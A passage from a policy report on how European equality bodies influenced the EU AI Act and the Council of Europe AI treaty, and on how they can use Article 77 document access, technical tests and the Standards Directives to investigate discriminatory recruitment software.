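| Demand | Adopted text |
|---|---|
| No exemption from high-risk status | Article 6 exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people |
| Impact assessments by public and private users, with input from equality bodies | Article 27 covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems; it requires no such input |
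| A right to complain, including for equality bodies without a victim | Article 85 lets any natural or legal person complain, but guarantees no reply on the outcome |
| A right to an explanation | Article 86 grants one for significant decisions based on most listed high-risk systems |
| A full ban on predictive policing | Article 5 bans predictions that a person will commit a crime if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits |
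| Biometric bans without exceptions | Article 5 contains bans with exceptions, several of them for the police |
| Usable documents for equality bodies | Article 77 gives access "in accessible language and format", for listed high-risk systems |

The dispute was over who decides whether a system is high-risk. The Council and industry worried about burdening low-risk uses. The exemption's four conditions cover tools that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already done, detect departures from earlier decisions, or prepare an assessment. Software that converts CVs into a common format, for example, is much less risky than software that rejects applicants. Equinet and ENNHRI replied that makers would be judging their own products and had an incentive to play down the risks. They also cited a negative opinion from the Parliament's legal service.

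The final text addresses part of this objection. Under *Article 6*, as published by the European Commission, a maker that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system, and a system that profiles people always remains high-risk. Ranking applicants by predicted performance is profiling, so recruitment software that does this cannot be exempted. But no outside authority has to approve an exemption before the product goes on sale.

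On impact assessments, the two networks argued that risks depend on where and how an organisation uses a system, which its maker cannot fully foresee. They also called the private sector a major source of discrimination. The opposing argument is that the maker has already examined the risks, so a small firm that buys the product would repeat work it is poorly equipped to do. Lawmakers focused on services that people depend on. The European Commission's Recital 96 mentions education, healthcare, social services and housing, along with banks and insurers.

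As a result, a town hall that buys recruitment software must assess its effects on applicants, while an ordinary private employer using the same product need not. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment must identify the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, the arrangements for human oversight and the steps to take if harm occurs. The user then reports the results to the market surveillance authority.

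Almost anyone can complain, but the right guarantees little. A complainant needs only grounds to suspect a breach of the Act, so an equality body with legal personality can complain without a victim. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account and follow its own procedures, according to *Article 85*, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Parliament's draft would have obliged it to tell complainants the outcome and whether they could go to court. The lawmakers reasoned in *Recital 170*, as published by the European Commission, that EU and national law already provide effective remedies. Equinet and ENNHRI had argued that many victims never learn they have something to complain about.

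The right to an explanation was a clearer gain. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) notes that the Commission's proposal contained no individual rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can now ask what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. They can ask even if a human made the final decision based on the system's output, so the right can cover a loan refusal that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. It applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same right, which answers the objection that the GDPR made it unnecessary.

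### Policing and biometrics

The networks got much less on police uses. They argued that human review does not make predictive policing safe, because officers tend to trust the computer and the data reflect past over-policing. The Act has a separate prohibition, but it covers only predictions of criminal risk made solely through profiling, according to the journal eucrim's summary of the Commission's guidelines. The argument for this narrower ban is that police may need software to help assess a suspect against facts already linked to a crime. Programs that forecast crime by district, which the Défenseur des droits had criticised in 2020, fall outside the ban because they do not make predictions about individuals. The ban also excludes software that looks only for administrative offences.

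The Act makes exceptions for police use of live facial recognition in public places. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, these include preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in certain serious crimes. Equinet and ENNHRI argued that there was no compelling evidence that these uses worked, and that the exceptions did not meet the necessity and proportionality requirements of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They cited the 2021 biometrics report of the Défenseur des droits and a Dutch case about anti-cheating software, not police cameras. This evidence gives more support to the claim that the technology can discriminate than to the claim that it does not help the police.

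The other two biometric bans also have gaps. Article 5 prohibits sorting individuals by biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, among other things. The list does not include sex, age or disability, and the police have an exception. The ban on emotion recognition applies only in workplaces and education, so it does not cover police interviews, and it has exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

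### Why matching words do not prove influence

The adopted wording on access to documents is very close to Equinet's. The European Commission's *Article 77* reproduces the 2024 text, which lawmakers have since amended. That text gives authorities access to documents "in accessible language and format" when they need them for "effectively fulfilling their mandates". In July 2023, Equinet's column had the first phrase exactly and the second with "mandate" in the singular. The Council's and Parliament's columns lacked the first phrase and had different wording for the second.

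Equinet is therefore a plausible source, but the negotiators did not adopt its whole text. They kept the limit to each authority's jurisdiction, which Equinet had deleted, and did not accept unclear documents as a separate ground for a technical test. The trilogue took place in private, and another organisation or one of the negotiators could have suggested the same words. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler traced the article's drafting without mentioning Equinet and found no explicit justification for the Council's main revisions.

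Two other matches do not establish that Equinet influenced the law. The reference to "the right to non-discrimination" appears in Equinet's amendment and in the final article, but the Council had already included it in its own text. The right to an explanation in Article 86 may have had several sources. Equinet had demanded such a right, but BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, also says that it "successfully called for" the article.

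Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler regret that Article 77 covers only the high-risk systems on the Act's list, because general-purpose models can also threaten people's rights. Equinet and ENNHRI had asked for comparable access to the AI Office's technical documents, but Article 77 does not provide it.

### The Council of Europe's treaty on AI

Equinet also tried to influence the Council of Europe's treaty on AI. As an observer on the negotiating committee, it could comment but not vote. Equinet's *Safeguarding equality in Europe* records that it commented on national and European oversight at the committee's meeting in February 2023, a month after becoming an observer.

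Equinet and ENNHRI then called for independent oversight in their *Joint ENNHRI-Equinet Statement to the Council of Europe Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The draft at the time provided for national supervisory authorities, and the networks wanted these to be able to investigate, handle individual complaints, issue decisions and, where appropriate, impose sanctions. They also wanted the authorities to have access to all necessary information, including source code, under strict confidentiality. At European level, they proposed that a committee of the member states monitor compliance, with advice from a standing group that included equality bodies. As in the AI Act negotiations, the networks sought a role for their own members, asking that the new authorities have a duty to inform and consult those members when human rights were at risk.

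The final treaty is vaguer than the early draft. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler observe that it requires "effective oversight mechanisms" instead of supervisory authorities. One argument for flexible wording is that the treaty was meant for countries beyond Europe. According to AlgorithmWatch, the United States, Japan and Canada also took part in the negotiations, and detailed rules on a new authority would probably have made it harder for such countries to join. AlgorithmWatch and more than 90 other civil society organisations nevertheless wanted the treaty to regulate the use of AI by companies and national security authorities.

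Equinet raised both points in a statement of concern on 14 March 2024, the last day of the committee's final session. In the written version, dated the next day, Equinet (2024) objected that the text did not ensure that private companies would respect human rights when using AI. The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but lets each state choose how to deal with the rest of the private sector. EU equality law, by contrast, already binds private employers and landlords. Equinet also wanted national security exceptions to be allowed only if they were provided for by law and were necessary and proportionate in a democratic society.

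Equinet also criticised the draft treaty for lacking clear criteria for banning the most harmful uses, regular involvement of affected people and civil society, an effective way to contest AI systems and their results, and strong independent oversight. It said the committee that prepared the negotiations had already agreed on critical elements that were missing from the text. Equinet accepted that it was too late to add them and asked for the meeting report to mention its concerns. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024.

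## Using the new rules to investigate an AI system

To investigate the recruitment software from the earlier example, which shortlisted 40% of applicants with an immigrant background and 57% of the others, an equality body must confirm that the employer uses such software, establish whether it is high-risk under the AI Act, obtain the documentation and perhaps ask for a technical test. It must then prove discrimination under equality law, which the AI Act does not replace.

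*European policy guidelines on AI and algorithm-driven discrimination* (Shrishak and Pénicaud, 2025) gives the most detailed advice on how to do this. Shrishak and Pénicaud wrote the guidelines as consultants to the Council of Europe, in collaboration with Belgium's Unia, Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman and Portugal's Commission for Citizenship and Gender Equality. They relied on desk research, Xenidis's report on legal gaps and five interviews with people from civil society organisations and equality bodies, including the Défenseur des droits. Because the duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply, Shrishak and Pénicaud had to interpret the law with hardly any practice to draw on. The EU has since changed some of the provisions the guidelines explain.

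### When the duties apply

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed the duties for systems on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses, including recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The Parliament and the Council approved the regulation in June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. Lawmakers justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

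Software already on the market has longer to comply. If a maker lawfully sold even one copy before December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, but a private employer's software has no such deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect, but a town hall's existing system may have until August 2030.

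Equality law applies during the postponement, so an employer whose software discriminates now is breaking the law. The delay does not affect equality bodies' right to request documents under Article 77, but for another year hardly any maker of recruitment software has to produce the documents these bodies would most want to see.

### Finding out that the system exists

Once the duties apply, Article 26 of the AI Act will require employers to tell people when a listed high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Some employers may not realise that this requirement covers them. Shrishak and Pénicaud cite a 2023 report by Sweden's Equality Ombudsman, which found that employers were unaware they were already using AI.

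Equality bodies can also overlook AI in the complaints they receive. Unia's complaint system has a field for recording whether AI was involved, but staff easily miss it because it is so deep in the forms. Their workload also makes it hard to notice when several people have complained about the same organisation. The guidelines recommend training the staff who take complaints and changing the software to show such patterns. This costs far less than hiring a data scientist and would help with other kinds of discrimination too.

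A new EU database will list high-risk systems. Makers must register their products, and public authorities must register their use of them with a summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment. Private employers need not register anything, so an equality body will be able to see that a town hall uses a certain recruitment product, but not which companies do. Information on police, migration and border systems goes into a closed section, and it is unclear whether equality bodies will have access to it.

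An equality body can start an inquiry itself, even if no victim comes forward. The Standards Directives require member states to give equality bodies this power, which some of these bodies did not have before. Market surveillance authorities must also inform the fundamental rights bodies listed under Article 77 when a maker reports a serious incident involving a breach of fundamental rights. Shrishak and Pénicaud want these notifications to be automatic, and would rather have equality bodies receive some false alarms than miss real cases.

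### Establishing whether it is high-risk

Recruitment software is on the list of sensitive uses, but Shrishak and Pénicaud warn that makers may claim an exemption by saying their CV-reading software performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task. This argument should fail if the software scores applicants, because scoring is profiling. The argument is more plausible for a program that only extracts names and qualifications, although one that misreads foreign diplomas could still prevent people from getting interviews.

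The guidelines advise equality bodies to search the database for doubtful exemptions and report them to the market surveillance authority, which can reclassify the system and fine a maker that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The Digital Omnibus has made the search harder. Makers that claim an exemption must still register the system and state which condition they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where the system is available. The French equality body could therefore find an exempted recruitment product in the database but be unable to tell whether it is sold in France.

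The maker must still document its full assessment before the product goes on sale, and national authorities can demand to see it. Under the amended Article 77, an equality body can now request the assessment through those authorities.

### Requesting the documents under Article 77

Article 77 applies to public bodies that supervise or enforce EU law on fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. An equality body qualifies only if its government puts it on a public list and notifies the European Commission and the other member states. The deadline for the first lists was 2 November 2024, but governments can add or remove institutions later. France has designated the Défenseur des droits.

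The Digital Omnibus rewrote the first paragraph of the article and added two more:

| | Article 77 as adopted in 2024 | Article 77 since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the request goes | Guidelines advised asking the maker, or the market surveillance authority if it already had the papers | The market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the maker or user if necessary |
| What it covers | Documentation required by the Act | Information or documentation under the Act |
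| Which systems | High-risk systems on the list of sensitive uses | No such limit in the paragraph on access |
| Form | "Accessible language and format" | Accessible language and a machine-readable electronic format |
| Timing | No time limit for access | "Without undue delay" |
| Cooperation | No general duty in this article | A mutual duty to cooperate closely and assist each other |

Two conditions remain: the body must need the material to fulfil its mandate effectively, and it must stay within its jurisdiction.

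For a small equality body, the new route is probably an improvement, because a company can more easily put off an institution that cannot fine it than the authority that supervises its products. But the equality body now depends on how quickly and how well another office works, and "without undue delay" sets no fixed deadline. Equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly. One with strong powers may therefore do better to write to the employer at once and use Article 77 for the maker's technical files.

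Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler had criticised the limit to listed high-risk systems, and its removal could matter a good deal. But an equality body can only obtain documents that exist, and the Act requires few for systems with light duties. The change is most useful for exempted systems, because their makers must at least have written down why they claimed the exemption.

Finding the right authority in France may take some work. The directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control coordinates supervision in practice, and more than ten other bodies, including the CNIL, are responsible for particular provisions. If one company makes both the recruitment tool and the general-purpose model it runs on, the EU's AI Office generally supervises the tool. The Office has the responsibilities of a market surveillance authority for such tools, so it should also be possible to send it a request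 under Article 77.

### Reading what arrives

The technical documentation should describe how the maker built and tested the system. Shrishak and Pénicaud advise equality bodies to check how the maker defined the groups it compared and whether it used more than one measure of fairness. Documentation that reports results by race and by sex, but not by the two combined, may not reveal, for example, that a welfare system wrongly cuts off Black women's benefits.

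The technical documentation can also omit a risk for a legal reason. The Act's risk management rules cover only risks that better design or technical information can reduce. A maker might therefore leave out a discriminatory effect it does not know how to fix, although Shrishak and Pénicaud argue that the documentation should still include it. Small companies may use a simplified form for this documentation, and the Digital Omnibus extended this option to somewhat larger firms. The guidelines had already objected that a company's size does not determine how much harm its system can do.

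Companies may also invoke trade secrets. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet*, a case on the GDPR right to an explanation, that a regulator or court, not the company, must weigh secrecy against the person's right. Shrishak and Pénicaud apply the same reasoning to documents under the AI Act. Their argument is persuasive, particularly when the recipient is a public institution, but the Court has not yet ruled on it.

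### Asking for a test

If the documents do not show whether someone has broken equality law or another law protecting fundamental rights, a listed body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system. The authority must do so within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely. The Digital Omnibus left this right unchanged, so it still applies only to high-risk systems. An equality body that doubts a system's exemption from the high-risk category must therefore get the authority to reclassify it before requesting a test.

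Shrishak and Pénicaud advise equality bodies to agree with the authority in advance on who will carry out tests, what the tests will examine, how long is reasonable and what close involvement means. Otherwise the two institutions may spend the first case negotiating these points. The authority can hire an outside expert, so neither institution necessarily needs its own laboratory.

In the recruitment case, a tester could submit the same CV twice, once with an address near the centre and once with an address far out. If the second gets a lower score, the software penalises distance. The link between distance and origin must still be proved. In the example, 67% of the applicants with an immigrant background live far out, compared with 11% of the others, but an employer that has never recorded applicants' origin cannot supply these figures.

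The Digital Omnibus partly addresses this problem, which Zuiderveen Borgesius described in 2018. The AI Act originally allowed only makers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. Employers and other users may now do so as well, if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must restrict access to the data, not share them with other parties, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. Equality bodies should therefore expect to receive, at best, the resulting rates, not the underlying data. The new rule also does not require employers to look for bias, and an employer that fears a lawsuit may prefer not to.

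### Proving discrimination and obtaining a remedy

The shortlisting rates and the test result would probably be enough for an equality body to make the employer justify the ranking. Cases are much harder to win without such figures. In 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that a university had not discriminated against a student by using anti-cheating software, although the student argued that the software's facial recognition worked less well for people with dark skin.

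The applicant can also ask for an explanation. The applicable law depends on how much the employer relied on the software. In *Schufa*, a judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a decision can count as fully automated if a score plays a "determining role" in it. An employer that invites the people at the top of the list without further review must therefore explain the logic of the ranking under the GDPR. If a recruiter reads every application and uses the ranking as one consideration among several, the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act is more useful.

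A complaint under the AI Act may lead the market surveillance authority to order a correction, take the product off the market or recall it. When it evaluates a risk to fundamental rights, the authority must inform the listed bodies and cooperate with them. It must also consult them about a system that complies with the AI Act but still poses a risk to people's rights. None of this compensates the rejected applicant, who is not a party to the procedure. Shrishak and Pénicaud therefore recommend going to an equality body first and want market surveillance authorities to refer people there.

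Courts can award compensation under equality law. In December 2020, a court in Bologna ordered the delivery company Deliveroo to pay €50,000 and publish the judgment in a national newspaper. Such cases are still rare. In France, civil society organisations have challenged the risk scores that the family benefits agency uses to select people for checks. They argue before the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, that the scores discriminate indirectly, partly because they lead to more checks on single parents, 95% of whom are women.

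### What the Standards Directives add

Member states had until 19 June 2026 to write the Standards Directives into national law. The directives require them to give equality bodies powers of inquiry, access to information, the means to assist victims, and a role in court. For the role in court, a state can let its equality body sue on behalf of victims, take part in proceedings to support them, or sue in its own name. Only one of the three is required, so the directives do not oblige France to let the Défenseur des droits bring cases itself.

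The right to information is important for equality bodies whose governments have left them off the Article 77 list. Shrishak and Pénicaud suggest that these bodies use it to request technical documentation and full impact assessments. It could also help listed bodies investigate simple automated systems that fall outside the legal definition of AI, because the right depends on suspected discrimination and not on the technology.

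Equality bodies' opinions and decisions must, where appropriate, include measures to remedy the discrimination and prevent it from recurring. In the recruitment case, an equality body could recommend that the employer remove distance from the ranking and reconsider the applicants it rejected. The directives also mention intersectional discrimination, but Shrishak and Pénicaud point out that the binding provision concerns prevention and promotion. They want equality bodies to press for a broader rule because AI systems are especially likely to cause intersectional discrimination.

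### The Council of Europe's recommendation

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 on equality and artificial intelligence* (2026), which its Committee of Ministers adopted on 4 March 2026, covers much of the same ground for all 46 member states. It does not bind them, and its wording is firmer on some subjects than on others:

- **Access and testing (paragraph 19):** states "should consider" giving equality bodies the right to obtain information and test AI systems.
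- **Burden of proof (paragraph 25):** states should apply their existing rules on evidence "or consider introducing" new ones. These could shift the burden of proof, notably where someone alleges that a maker or user took no steps against bias.
- **Resources (paragraph 33):** states "should ensure" that equality bodies have the staff, technology, money and independence they need to deal with AI.
- **Court action (paragraph 34):** states "should ensure", but only "where appropriate in the national context", that equality bodies can bring cases or take part in them.
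- **Inquiries (paragraph 36):** states "should consider" giving equality bodies the power to investigate.

The text is thus weakest on the powers an equality body needs at the start of a case. A lawyer who can go to court but has no right to see how the software works will often have little to present. Under other paragraphs, which partly make up for this, states should require makers and users to record what they have done about bias, so that equality bodies and affected people can receive this information, particularly in legal proceedings.

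EU members already have firmer duties on access and inquiries under the AI Act and the Standards Directives, so the recommendation could make more difference in the 19 Council of Europe states outside the EU, if their governments choose to follow it. Under the recommendation, governments should regularly review their progress and report to the Committee of Ministers. According to the Council of Europe's *Equality and Artificial Intelligence*, the Council's anti-discrimination committee plans to compile examples of good national practice by the end of 2027.

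### Equinet and the technical standards

Technical standards will partly determine how useful the documentation is. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are drafting standards that specify how makers can meet the AI Act's general requirements, such as examining data for bias. A maker that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. If a standard required only separate error rates for men and women, many makers would probably measure nothing else, and equality bodies would receive files with no error rates by origin or disability.

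Equinet took part in the project Equality by Design, Deliberation and Oversight, which aimed to build equality safeguards into these standards. Academics in the project also advised on cases of AI discrimination. In 2025, Equinet published an analysis of which documents equality bodies could request and how to understand files that follow the standards. Shrishak and Pénicaud drew on this analysis. Even if the final standards are weaker than hoped, this work helps equality bodies because they will know what is missing. An employer that follows a standard can still be liable under equality law.

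### Whether equality bodies can afford to use these powers

To use most of these powers, an equality body needs staff who can read a technical file, follow a test and pursue a case for years. Many bodies lack such staff. The Council of Europe's recommendation acknowledges that equality bodies face difficulties in preventing and remedying discrimination by AI, and calls the need to address these difficulties urgent.

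The Standards Directives now require governments to give equality bodies the human, technical and financial resources necessary for all their tasks, and the recitals mention the assessment of AI systems. The recitals also say that an institution with several mandates, as the Défenseur des droits has, must have enough resources for its equality work. But the directives set no minimum budget or number of staff. Equinet argues that equality bodies are best placed to determine what they need. Governments still decide how much to provide, even though equality bodies would investigate some of the governments' own systems.

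Sharing expertise is more promising in the short term. The Défenseur des droits can turn to PEReN, whose roughly 20 data scientists work for all central agencies and regulators. The Défenseur des droits also has a seat on the CNIL's board and hears about all the cases the CNIL receives. Shrishak and Pénicaud suggest that equality bodies in different countries develop investigation tools together, as data protection authorities have done for auditing websites. They add that such arrangements need safeguards for independence. These safeguards would matter if the Défenseur des droits needed PEReN's help to examine one of the economy ministry's systems, because PEReN is part of that ministry.

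Even with borrowed experts, an equality body needs its own staff to notice suspicious complaints, ask the right questions and decide whether a statistical difference amounts to discrimination. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated the childcare benefits system on its own initiative, and the work took so many resources that the institute considered it best to train its own lawyers and also hire data scientists. Most equality bodies can realistically aim to carry out a few carefully chosen investigations, but not regular checks on the thousands of employers that use recruitment software.
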